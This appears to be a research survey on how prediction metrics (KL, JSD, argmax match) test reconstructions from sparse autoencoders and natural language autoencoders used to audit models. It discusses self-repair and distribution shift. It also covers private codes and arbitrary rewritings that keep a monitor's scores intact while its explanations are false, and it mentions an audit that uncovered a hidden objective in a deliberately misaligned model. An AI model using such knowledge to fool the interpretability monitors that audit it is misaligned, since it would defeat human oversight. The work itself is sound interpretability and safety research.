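EleutherAI used loss and KL to test whether text descriptions of an SAE's entries contain enough information to rebuild an activation. The SAE, for layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B, has about 131,000 entries, of which roughly 50 are active at a time. Llama 3.1 8B used a passage and descriptions of entries to predict which ones were active. The SAE's decoder could then turn the predicted entries back into an activation.

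EleutherAI first checked how many of the active entries a reconstruction needs. On 100 sequences of 64 tokens, it replaced the original activations with reconstructions that kept only some of the active entries, using the full SAE as the ceiling. With just the strongest 20%, KL from the original run was of the same order of magnitude as with the full SAE. The strongest entries recovered a large part of the loss even when fewer than half were kept. When EleutherAI chose entries at random, it needed most of them. The number of correct entries is therefore a poor guide to the predictions unless one also knows how strong those entries were.

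Llama found 42% of the active entries on average, or 58% when it also received a score for the quality of each description. It found strong entries more often than weak ones, which helped, but KL still varied widely over 1,000 prompts. Even when Llama found more than half of the active entries, missing a few of the strongest could push KL above 10 nats. If the original run gave a token a probability of 1, a KL that high means the substituted run gave it a probability below 0.00005. Because of these extreme values, EleutherAI reported the median KL and the middle half of the results instead of the mean.

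This version of the task was easier because Llama did not have to predict how strongly each entry was active and was not penalized for false alarms. When EleutherAI tested those abilities separately, the correlation between predicted and true strengths was at most 0.21. Llama correctly rejected about 90% of inactive entries, but with 131,000 entries, a 10% error rate adds about 13,000 false ones to the 50 that are active. In preliminary experiments, replacing the encoder entirely with predictions from text destroyed almost all of the model's performance.

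These results show that a description can look accurate on one score and still produce a reconstruction that ruins the prediction. They don't carry over directly to NLAs, which don't have to judge thousands of entries separately.

### What an average over ordinary text hides

KL and JSD can also miss important errors if researchers report only an average. Deshpande's readout-preserving SAEs, described earlier, are an example. The table compares each one with its paired standard SAE, on web text and on the prompts with two names. A ratio below 1 favours the readout-preserving SAE.

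| Pair | Squared error, ratio | KL on web text, ratio | Accuracy on names, percentage points | Added error in the names' logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.991 | −2.39 | 0.121 |
| 2 | 0.997 | 0.974 | −0.88 | 0.076 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.978 | −1.51 | 0.109 |

Deshpande decided in advance that the new SAE would pass if its KL on web text was no more than 1% higher than the standard SAE's, and it passed easily in all three pairs. On the same text, loss and the share of unchanged top tokens were either better with the new SAE or not clearly different. None of these averages showed the weakness that appeared on the prompts with names. The original model answers 99.66% of those prompts correctly, so the task was well within its ability.

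Such choices can have little effect on the average, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the average KL on web text is 0.1 nats, and one position in a thousand requires the model to choose between names. If a new SAE adds 1 nat of KL at each of those positions, enough to cut the right name's probability from nearly 1 to 0.37, the overall average rises by only 0.001 nats, or 1%. An improvement of just over 1% at all the other positions would more than offset this.

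JSD and argmax match are no better at catching these errors. Even if the substitution completely reversed all of those choices, average JSD would rise by at most 0.0007 nats and argmax match would fall by 0.1 percentage points.

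## Can predictions survive a bad reconstruction?

Predictions can survive a bad reconstruction, sometimes even at positions where the lost information matters. Later layers may get the same information from elsewhere in the text, or partly make up for its absence. The loss may also have no effect until many tokens later, or until the model processes a different kind of text. In each case p and q are similar where the experimenter compares them, so argmax match, top-10 overlap and JSD all look good.

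### Information at other positions

When a reconstruction replaces the activation at only one position, later layers can still retrieve the lost information from earlier positions. Suppose a text names a city in its first sentence and the model has to repeat the name ten sentences later. Even if the reconstruction at the final position loses the city completely, a later layer could still copy the name from the first sentence.

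This becomes less likely towards the end of the model, and impossible after the last layer. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used this fact to check its method on Mamba-130M, a small model that passes information between positions without attention. It copied one position's activation from a run on one input into a run on another, then measured how much of the difference in the correct label's logit the copy restored. After the last layer, the copy restored 100%, as it must. One layer earlier, where other positions could still interfere, it restored close to 100%. A substitution in a middle layer leaves many more layers in which other positions can contribute.

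Some information is also concentrated at particular positions. Bazzani and Mossing applied NLAs to versions of Qwen3-8B trained to keep a secret word. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the word far more often at the start of the model's reply than anywhere else. If the model retrieves the word from there, replacing an activation in the middle of the reply is a poor test of whether the reconstruction kept the word.

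The edited-rhyme experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows how to check whether substituting a rebuilt activation is an informative test. Substituting an activation rebuilt from an explanation about a mouse changed Claude Haiku 3.5's rhyme but not Claude Opus 4.6's.

Suppose they had used the unedited explanation on Opus 4.6. The couplet would presumably have ended in "rabbit", but that would be no evidence that the reconstruction carried the plan, because an activation about a mouse didn't change the model's behaviour either. On Haiku 3.5 the same result would be some evidence, because there a wrong vector did change the rhyme.

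The line break does matter to Opus 4.6, however. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also kept the original activation and added the difference between the edited and unedited reconstructions to it. Once the added vector was at least half as long as the activation, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit". The replacement may have been a weaker push in the same direction. Two vectors of equal length differ by less than half that length if their cosine similarity is above 0.875, and the two reconstructions may have been that similar because their explanations shared most of their wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest other reasons for the limited success of their edits. For example, the plan may matter more at a different layer, or the reconstructor may have rebuilt it imperfectly.

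Replacing the activations at every position leaves none of the original ones in place. Zhou did this when running one model's later layers on another model's activations, so those layers had to recompute everything they pass between positions. Zhou also put a model's own activations back into it and got exactly the original logits, which rules out a fault in the substitution code.

When replacing every activation takes too much compute, as it often does with an NLA, the experimenter can interfere with attention instead. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* makes chosen attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, give equal weight to every token so far. The heads then can't single out the token that holds the missing information. If this worsens predictions much more in the substituted run than in the original run, the later layers were probably using other positions to recover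 what the reconstruction had lost.

### Later layers that make up for a loss

Later layers may recompute missing information even when every activation at a layer is a reconstruction. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B complete prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They passed the activation for the name through only some of the layers. At the skipped layers, they supplied activations from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates. For most facts, at least two sets of layers were each enough to produce the right answer. The alternative set was longer and extended deeper into the model than the one normally used.

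A reconstruction that preserves who the person is but loses her language might therefore still lead the model to predict "German" and score well. A researcher who took that score as evidence that the reconstruction contained her language would be wrong.

Later layers also partly compensate for damage. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, demonstrated this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 prompts that ask for facts. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured each layer's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the top token's logit at the unembedding. A later attention layer often added more than before, and late feed-forward layers that normally lower that logit lowered it less. In the middle of the model, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

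Compensation of that size has an even larger effect on JSD, because JSD grows with the square of a small change. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, the top one leads by 2 logits, and a reconstruction loses information worth 0.6 logits of that lead. Without compensation, the lead falls to 1.4 logits and JSD is 0.0058 nats. If later layers restore 70% of the loss, the lead is 1.82 logits and JSD is 0.00045 nats, about one-thirteenth as much. The top token matches in both cases.

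Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the finding to single attention heads, several families of models and ordinary text. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and defined self-repair as the part of the lost direct effect that doesn't show up as a drop in the final logit. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so they doubted that a single mechanism explained it.

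One of the mechanisms Rushing and Nanda found is the rescaling before the unembedding. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the final vector, and the rescaling then enlarges everything that remains. If the vector becomes 2% shorter, a token with a logit of 15 gains about 0.3, enough to offset the loss of a head that had contributed 0.3. They estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they call this figure a rough indication. An experimenter can remove this effect by holding the rescaling factor at its value from the original run.

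Replacing a head's whole output is more drastic than substituting a reconstruction, which usually loses only part of the information. But more recent experiments suggest that later layers respond to partial losses too, so compensation may also matter for reconstructions.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the judgement. They changed these neurons' values in steps from those on a true statement to those on a matching false one, and the reverse. Of 81 later units that the neurons could affect, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change. Of these 68, 52 oppose the judgement's signal even in the undamaged model. When the signal weakens, they oppose it less, which looks like repair although nothing new has switched on.

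If this account is right, a reconstruction that loses 30% of a signal also loses 30% of the opposition to it. Ahmad and colleagues tested only units whose output weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, so 52 out of 68 is not an estimate for the whole model. In their experiments, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's figure might suggest.

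*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) tested a kind of damage closer to a reconstruction error. It stored the weights of certain attention heads in Pythia-410M at 4 bits per number, using deliberately poor settings. The heads still worked, but less precisely, and the rest of the model compensated. In a separate test on GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads led to 0.97 logits of repair, of which other heads and feed-forward layers supplied 0.51.

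Something similar happens without any damage. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between the outputs of neighbouring layers is about −0.2. Doubling a layer's output makes the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing the output can make the next layer write in the same direction, which would help replace it.

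They also measured the response to small changes in different directions. If a layer responds to a small error δ by adding λδ, the error after that layer is (1 + λ)δ. For many of the directions in which the preceding layer had written most, λ was close to −1, so a single layer would remove almost all of the error. In other directions λ was about 0.5, so the error would grow by half. The pattern was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. Much of the evidence on SAE reconstructions comes from GPT-2 small, so some reconstruction errors that would change GPT-2's predictions may have little effect on those of newer models.

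In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) look for the components that compensate by measuring how much removing each component changes the predictions, first in the intact model and then after removing the main components for the task. The components whose effect grows most are the likely backups. When GPT-2 small chooses between two names, the right name leads by 2.57 logits. Removing the three main heads changes that lead by only 0.28 logits because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The method also did better than random selection on eight other models.

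To confirm that the backup heads did the repairing, Gong and colleagues removed the main heads while holding the backups at their outputs from the original run. The lead then fell sharply. A reconstruction can be tested the same way, by running the substitution once as usual and once with the suspected backups held fixed. If JSD is much higher with the backups fixed, compensation was hiding part of the loss.

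If every later component were held fixed, its output would still come from the original activation. The comparison would then measure only the error's direct effect on the logits and would miss the effect of losing information that later layers needed.

### Effects that appear many tokens later

Comparing next-token predictions can't detect the loss of information that the model uses only later. In the rhyme experiment, Opus 4.6 appears to choose its rhyme at the line break, but "rabbit" is the seventh word of the next line. The line's first word, "His", could just as well begin a line ending in "mouse". A reconstruction that lost the planned rhyme could therefore score perfectly on all three metrics at the line break.

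One way to test for a delayed effect is to keep the text fixed and compare p and q at later positions too. The experimenter lets the original model write the couplet, reruns the model on the finished text with the reconstruction substituted at the line break, and compares the predictions just before "rabbit". This test can still miss a lost plan, because the text before that point contains "carrot", "hunger" and "starving", from which the model might guess "rabbit" without having planned it.

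Information can also bypass the substitution through the layers below it. Those layers process the line break normally, so later tokens can attend to its original activations there. Since NLAs usually work on middle-to-late layers, much of the plan may already have reached later positions this way. Replacing the activations at those positions too would block this route.

The alternative is to compare whole generations by letting both runs write their own continuations many times and counting how often each ends in "rabbit". This detects a plan that shapes the whole line as well as its last word. It takes many samples, because even adding the edit direction to Opus 4.6's activation changed the rhyme only about half the time.

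Small differences can also accumulate during generation if reconstructions replace the activations at every position. If both runs always output their most likely token, the argmax match rate is *a* at each position, and mismatches are independent, then the chance that the two runs produce the same *n* tokens is *aⁿ*.

| Argmax match per token | Identical 20-token outputs | Identical 100-token outputs |
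|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% |

The per-token argmax match rate can't replace a test on whole outputs. If each token had an independent 95% chance of matching, only about one 100-token output in 170 would be identical. Real mismatches are unlikely to be independent, since they occur mostly where the model is uncertain, and some texts have many more such positions than others. If half of the outputs always match and the other half match at 90% of positions, the average is still 95%, but about half of the 100-token outputs are identical.

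Requiring identical text is also too strict for many purposes. In Zhou's test on maths problems, one changed token lowered accuracy by only about 3 percentage points. For a task with a definite answer, it makes more sense to compare how often the two runs answer correctly.

The KL divergence between the two runs' distributions over whole outputs is the sum of the average KLs at each position, measured on text sampled from the original run. JSD does not add up this way. An average KL of 0.02 nats per token, which would usually look small, becomes 2 nats over 100 tokens. A text sampled from the original run would then be about 7 times as likely under that run as under the substituted one (geometric mean).

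### New kinds of text

Good scores on one kind of text may not carry over to another. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) showed this in small models trained to close brackets correctly. The training data had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer's attention by projecting the vectors that determine it onto a few dimensions.

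They compared the original and simplified models using argmax match, which they call "same prediction", and the JSD between the models' attention patterns rather than their next-token distributions. With only four dimensions, the simplified model matched the original on nearly 100% of predictions when the arrangement of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new arrangements, the original model was still almost always right, but the simplified one often disagreed with it. Testing only familiar arrangements would have suggested that four dimensions were enough.

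A simplified model can also be more accurate than the original. When Friedman and colleagues made each position attend only to its highest-scoring token, the simplified model matched the original except on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where it was slightly more accurate. A researcher using it to predict the original's behavior on deep nesting would have overestimated the original's accuracy.

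Simplified versions of larger models trained to complete Java code were also less faithful on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, and the gap varied with the type of prediction. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the gap is larger when the model has to use one feature precisely, as in matching brackets, than when several nearby clues point to the same answer.

Compression can cause such failures by discarding the directions along which activations vary least. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained a small network to compute one easy feature and one hard one. With only the two directions along which its activations varied most, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four directions to do better on the hard feature. If predictions on ordinary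 text rarely depend on such a feature, discarding it hardly changes the average score on that text.

NLA training may have a similar effect. Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions at first became more useful for identifying a book's historical period, then became less useful even as reconstruction continued to improve. They suggest that this information may contribute too little to reconstruction to be included in the description.

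Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, give a geometric explanation of why SAEs and transcoders can fail on new text. The directions along which activations vary most depend on the text, but the dictionary is fixed after training. For example, suppose all training activations lie along one line and the dictionary contains only that direction. If activations from new text lie along a line at 30° to it, the dictionary captures cos² 30°, or 75%, of their squared length. At 60° it captures only 25%, even though it reconstructed the training activations perfectly.

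Lim and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the avoidable squared error grows with the square of the mismatch between the two sets of directions. The theorem concerns squared error, so it doesn't determine how much the predictions change. To correct the mismatch, they rotate the dictionary towards the new activations and refit it, leaving the encoder unchanged. This requires no labels or gradient-based training. In their tests of causal faithfulness, this method did at least as well as retraining on the new text.

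About 95% of the activations used to train the NLAs for Claude came from text like that used in pretraining, whereas auditors apply the NLAs to conversations and agent transcripts. There is some evidence that they generalize, since they helped uncover a hidden objective in a deliberately misaligned model even though their training data did not include the documents that had taught the model about that objective. But an argmax match or JSD measured on web pages is still weak evidence about the unusual transcripts auditors care about. Those transcripts need their own measurement, reported separately from the average over ordinary text.

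### When a useful reconstruction looks bad

The metrics can also make a reconstruction look worse than it is if it preserves the information but has the wrong length. Most current models rescale the activation before each attention or feed-forward part, so the vector a layer adds depends little on the activation's length. But the length affects how far that vector shifts the activation's direction. If a layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to an activation of length 3, the sum points 18° away from the activation. If the reconstruction has the correct direction but a length of 1, adding the same vector shifts its direction by 45°.

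Giving every reconstruction a typical length doesn't always solve this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B occasionally produces activations far longer than the rest, and rescaling these to a typical length would shrink them drastically. The experimenter can measure the effect of length alone by rescaling the original activation to the reconstruction's length, running the model and checking how much the predictions change.

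A reconstruction can also have the right length and still be unlike any vector that the model normally produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) showed that many common interventions create such vectors. Some differences are harmless because later layers do not use those directions. Others activate pathways that ordinary inputs do not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues may have seen a mild case when they pushed Opus 4.6 towards "mouse". At strengths that eliminated "rabbit", fewer than 80% of completions ended in "mouse" or "house", partly because the text had begun to break down. One completion reached "mouse" but then added a stray comment, ending with "that of a mouse. (Slightly humorous context intended)".

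Unfamiliar vectors can also mislead in the other direction. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that a dormant pathway may produce the expected output through a mechanism the model does not normally use. The distance between a reconstruction and the model's usual activations is not enough to tell whether the difference is harmful.

When a reconstruction changes the model's predictions, a researcher can train a simple classifier to recover the information of interest from the reconstructions. If the classifier fails, the reconstruction has probably lost the information or holds it in a form too complicated for the classifier. If it succeeds, the information is still there, and the predictions must have changed for another reason. The vector may have the wrong length or be unlike the activations the model normally processes, the reconstruction may have lost other information, or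 the model's later layers may be unable to use the information in its new form.

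## Does preserving predictions show that an explanation of the activation is true?

A substitution can leave every prediction unchanged even if the text used to build the substituted vector is false. Argmax match, top-10 overlap and JSD compare p with q, and the text affects q only through that vector. The three metrics therefore measure functional faithfulness, which is how far a reconstruction has the same effect in the model as the original activation. Descriptive faithfulness, which is how accurately a readable explanation describes the activation, needs a separate test.

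In an example from *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the source text says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's explanation is right that someone's real name has just appeared and that a full stop or a continuation should follow, but it gives the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. If the reconstruction preserved only the fact that a surname had just ended, the model might still predict the same punctuation as before, and all three metrics could be nearly perfect even though every name in the explanation was wrong.

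An explanation can also be true but useless for reconstruction. For example, "The model is processing text" is true of every activation, so a reconstructor given only that explanation can do little better than return the mean activation.

### Identifying without describing

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld argue that a reconstructor needs only enough information to identify the activation. A library shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents, and phrases in an explanation could work the same way. If the verbalizer uses a phrase consistently, the reconstructor can learn which vector goes with it, whether or not the phrase is true.

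Some researchers judge an explanation by whether an independent intervention could refute it. When Claude Haiku 3.5 is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, an internal feature for Texas becomes active before the model answers "Austin". Researchers suppressed that feature and put in one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the answer had not changed in this way, the explanation that the model uses the Texas feature to reach "Austin" would have failed. An NLA's score offers no comparable check, because the reconstructor used to score the explanation was trained alongside the verbalizer that produced it.

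Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a version of this argument. Let σ be any one-to-one rewriting of texts, such as swapping "rabbit" and "mouse" wherever they occur. Make the verbalizer apply σ to each explanation z, and make the reconstructor undo it before processing the text:

AR(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = AR(z)

The reconstruction is the same as before, so its FVE is too, although a description of a rabbit now mentions a mouse.

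The proof covers every score that depends only on the rebuilt vector, including the three prediction metrics. The same vector produces the same q, so argmax match, top-10 overlap and JSD don't change. Training NLAs on KL instead of squared error would reward information that matters more for prediction, but it wouldn't remove the problem, because the rewriting would leave the KL unchanged too.

Information in an explanation can still improve prediction metrics when it doesn't reduce squared error. Lek and colleagues prove that, for activations and reconstructions of length 1, the lowest achievable average squared error is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the mean of the activations compatible with the explanation. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. Learning that it is horizontal rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so the lowest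 achievable error remains 2. But if each direction leads to a different top token, a reconstructor that guesses one of the possible directions achieves an argmax match of 50% with this information and 25% without it. The improvement would be the same if the explanation said "vertical" and the reconstructor had learned to treat that as "horizontal".

The proof doesn't show that real NLAs swap words like this, and Denamganaï acknowledges that reconstruction and truth may be correlated in the NLAs that training produces. Arbitrary codes are discouraged by the fine-tuning on English summaries, called the warm start, and by a penalty for drift from that style. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that paraphrasing explanations or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, which is evidence against codes that depend on the exact wording. However, this test wouldn't detect a code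 that used invented names, because the names would stay the same in a paraphrase or translation.

### False explanations that rebuild well

A 2026 experiment that Denamganaï cites tested whether an NLA needs true explanations to learn reconstruction. The experimenters trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B. One had the normal warm start. For the other, Claude picked out the important features of each text and wrote false statements related to them. For a notice about a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. Joint training then proceeded as usual, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims in explanations of 1,000 new texts.

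| Warm start | Stage | FVE | Plausible claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | After warm start | 0.61 | 21% |
| Normal summaries | After joint training | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False statements | After warm start | 0.33 | 0.08% |
| False statements | After joint training | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The falsely started NLA ended only 0.02 behind the normal NLA in FVE, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Joint training also improved the normal NLA's reconstruction, while the plausible share of its claims fell by nearly two-thirds.

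The false explanations contained some truth. Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to make everything false, and the claims it invented stayed close to the topic. An NLA whose warm start used only the last paragraph of each summary, which concerns the final token, reached an FVE of 0.67. A few correct words may therefore account for most of the reconstruction's accuracy. Alternatively, the reconstructor may have learned how Claude's false statements relate to the texts that prompted them.

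Another 2026 experiment, on Qwen 3.6-27B, tested which words the reconstructor depends on. About 90% of the NLA's specific claims, such as names, numbers and quotations, had no support in the source text. Replacing these details with others of the same kind lowered FVE by an average of 0.219 over 400 explanations, compared with only 0.072 for rewriting the topics and style while keeping the details. The NLA's FVE was about 0.41, so the mostly false details seem to have accounted for about half of it.

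That estimate is uncertain because the experimenter didn't replace true and false details separately, and the true ones may have mattered most. *Some observations about NLA explanations* reports that replacing a paragraph with one from a random explanation consistently hurt reconstruction more than deleting it, so part of the 0.219 may come from misleading new names rather than the loss of the old ones.

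The same experimenter then added a reward for details that appear in the source text. During another 800 training steps, the share of such details rose from 12% to 42%, while FVE went from 0.413 to 0.419. Explanations with an FVE of about 0.41 can therefore differ widely in how many of their details are true.

### Better reconstruction, worse explanations

Bazzani and Mossing found the late decline in how well NLA descriptions reveal a book's historical period by averaging over 12 training runs on Qwen3-8B, three for each of four NLA designs. Every evaluation improved sharply in the first 100 of 500 iterations. After that, the historical-period score and a second score fell while the reconstruction reward continued to rise. For the second score, Qwen had to answer maths problems immediately, and a judge checked whether the explanation mentioned a plausible solution method.

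These declines are evidence that the explanations became less useful, not that they made false claims, since an explanation can stop mentioning a book's period without stating the wrong one.

Lek and colleagues measured falsehood more directly. They retrained NLAs on three open models and scored the explanations with an index that combines the share of unsupported or contradicted claims with the number of writing defects. The index rose with FVE during training, and the correlations were 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. Any two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated, so these figures don't show that better reconstruction causes false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs. The two results differ perhaps because the models or the judges did. Neither suggests that improving reconstruction makes explanations truer.

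An explanation can contain false claims and still carry a lot of usable information. Lek and colleagues found that 76% to 93% of claims in explanations from four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models were unsupported or contradicted. Yet a language model given only the explanation could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time.

Denamganaï measured this gap between identifying a conversation and describing it. For each of 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, a language model wrote short true accounts, then up to eight false versions of each with one or two details changed. Monitors were scored on how well they ranked a true account above either these altered versions or accounts of other conversations. A score of 0% meant doing no better than with evidence from the wrong conversation, and 100% meant ranking perfectly. Monitors using the NLA scored 58%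 to 74% when the alternatives described other conversations. When the alternatives were altered versions of the true account, a language model reading the explanation scored 12%, while the same model scored at least 92% when it read the conversation itself. Some of the loss must come from omissions, because a short explanation can't include every detail that might be changed.

### What the prediction metrics would add

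These experiments either scored the rebuilt vectors geometrically or evaluated the text. None compared p with q, so they don't show whether the false explanations were functionally faithful.

Repeating the false-warm-start experiment with the three metrics would help settle this. If reconstructions from the two NLAs had similar JSDs and match rates, false explanations would preserve predictions about as well as ordinary ones. If the falsely started NLA did much worse, its reconstructions would contain errors that matter to later layers but lower FVE only slightly. Even then, the metrics would only rank an NLA with 7.6% plausible claims above one with 0.7%, without identifying which claims were true.

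In the experiment on names and numbers, the metrics would show whether later layers use the information in those details. A large fall in FVE with little change in JSD would mean the details mainly help reconstruct parts of the activation that hardly affect the next-token prediction. In Bazzani and Mossing's training runs, if JSD kept improving while the historical-period score fell, that would show that prediction metrics can also miss the loss of information about the period. This is plausible because a book's period rarely determines its next word.

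### Evidence that the claims matter

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that true claims help reconstruction more than false ones. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to split the Opus 4.6 NLA's explanations into claims and check each one against the source text. They then deleted one claim at a time and measured the change in reconstruction error. Deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those related to the text increased it more than deleting unrelated ones.

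These differences are averages, and they were noisy within individual texts, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier". The type of claim may also explain part of the result, because claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about its details. The finding on related falsehoods fits the argument that explanations identify activations without describing them. For example, an explanation of a text about Korean historical records could name a chronicle that the text never mentions and still help the reconstructor produce an activation in the right region of the activation space.

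Their steering experiments are stronger evidence because they changed the model's behaviour. In one, they gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt containing a formula that rewards even numbers, then asked it for a random odd integer. It almost always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanations and, as in the rhyme experiment described earlier, added the resulting change in the reconstructions to the original activation. Odd answers became more common than with a random vector of the same kind, and every answer was still a number.

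In the rhyme experiment, the edit contained the word "mouse", so it might just have made that word more likely. Here the edit changed only the sign of the reward, and the model had to derive its answer from that change. The reconstructor must therefore turn "reward" and "penalty" into vectors whose effects on the model roughly match the words' ordinary meanings.

That result tests the step from text to vector. It doesn't show that the verbalizer described the original activation correctly, because adding a "penalty" direction might change the answer whatever that activation contained. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice but question whether it is a belief about rewards. It could instead be a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs, and the same steering would move each of these in the same direction. The behaviour also depended on small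 details of the prompt, and the experiment did not appear to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

### Editing one claim at a time

A more informative test would edit one claim, substitute the rebuilt activation, and check whether the predictions change as the claim implies. The closest existing version is by Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, who changed 1,517 specific claims from a released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, one at a time. Dingeto rescaled cosine similarity so that 0 is the average for mismatched activations and 1 is a perfect copy:

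r = (cosine − mismatched average) / (1 − mismatched average)

The unedited explanations scored 0.84. A claim counted as "grounded" if changing it lowered r by more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, only 2.1% of claims were grounded. This is a lower bound, because in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The low percentage is compatible with the large effect of replacing all names and numbers together, since many details could each contribute a little.

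Dingeto's test stops at the rebuilt vector, and a change in that vector may not matter to the model. Adding a substitution gives the following procedure, using the Dallas question as an example:

1. Find a claim with a consequence for the next token, such as "the city is in Texas". Before running anything, write down what should happen if it changes. With California in place of Texas, "Sacramento" should gain on "Austin".
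2. Change only that claim. Leave out claims that name the predicted answer, because editing those could raise the new answer's probability directly.
3. Rebuild an activation from each version of the explanation and restore the original length.
4. Substitute each one in a separate run. Call the resulting distributions q₀ for the unedited explanation and q₁ for the edited one.
5. Check that q₀ is close to p, then measure the movement between the two answers:

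shift = ln(q₁(Sacramento) / q₁(Austin)) − ln(q₀(Sacramento) / q₀(Austin))

If the probability of "Austin" falls from 0.60 to 0.20 and that of "Sacramento" rises from 0.02 to 0.30, the log ratio of the two probabilities shifts by 3.8 nats in the expected direction. Reporting the JSD between q₀ and q₁ alongside this shift helps show how much else changed, but JSD can't replace the shift because it would also be large if the edit simply garbled the prediction.

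The test needs comparison edits. Paraphrasing the claim should barely change the predictions, and changing an unrelated claim shouldn't shift them toward Sacramento. Dingeto also found that when an edit alters more than the intended claim, claims can look several times more important than they are.

A second reconstructor can reveal private codes. In small synthetic experiments where the true content of every activation was known, Dingeto found false wording that reconstruction depended on. When the grounding test used a reconstructor that had never trained on that NLA's explanations, the share of this wording that passed fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims still passed. If the shift towards Sacramento disappears with an independent reconstructor, the original one was probably using "Texas" as a code.

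Another way to find codes is to correct a known falsehood in the explanation. Suppose the explanation places Dallas in Ohio, but the substituted run still predicts "Austin". Changing "Ohio" to "Texas" should preserve or improve the prediction if the reconstructor uses the words in their ordinary sense. If the correction makes the prediction worse, the false word was probably carrying information that the true word does not.

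The reconstructor is itself a language model, so it may add information about Texas that the original activation lacked. To test for this, the experimenter should also run the model on the same question with Oakland in place of Dallas, and copy the real activation from that run into the Dallas run. If this also changes the prediction from "Austin" to "Sacramento", the model uses information about the location at that position. The activation might still encode only the city, and later layers might compute the state.

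A failed test is harder to interpret. The claim may be false, or the same information may also be present at other positions. The second explanation is probably why substituting a rebuilt activation left Opus 4.6's rhyme unchanged. If the real Oakland activation also has no effect, the position is unsuitable for the test.

Many claims that interest auditors don't imply a particular next token. An explanation might be that the model believes it is being tested, when the activation only represents that the prompt looks artificial. Šekrst and Geld point out that making a prompt more realistic would affect both. A better test would compare a natural-looking prompt that gives the model good reason to think it is being tested with an artificial-looking prompt that gives it good reason to think it isn't, because the two interpretations imply different results for these prompts.

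## How should an experiment with these metrics be set up and reported?

An experiment with these metrics needs control runs as well as the original and substituted runs. Without the controls, nobody can tell whether a reconstruction with a JSD of 0.06 nats has lost a small part of what the activation contributes to the predictions or nearly all of it.

### Choices to make before the first run

The test texts should resemble the texts people will use the tool on, and they should not appear in its training data. It also helps to set some text aside, unread, until the plan is final. Deshpande chose the SAEs' training settings on one range of a web dataset, then fixed the metric, sample size and pass mark before looking at a fresh range of 10 million tokens for the final test.

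Within each text, random positions are the safest choice. One experimenter used the NLA for Gemma 3 12B to rebuild activations at 20,000 random tokens of chat text, and found that spaces and punctuation were harder to reconstruct than whole words. A sample of only whole words would therefore probably overstate reconstruction quality. The first token of each text has an unusual activation, so it is best left out or reported separately. Compute may limit the sample size, since an NLA that writes 500 tokens per explanation has to generate about 250,000 tokens to cover 500 positions.

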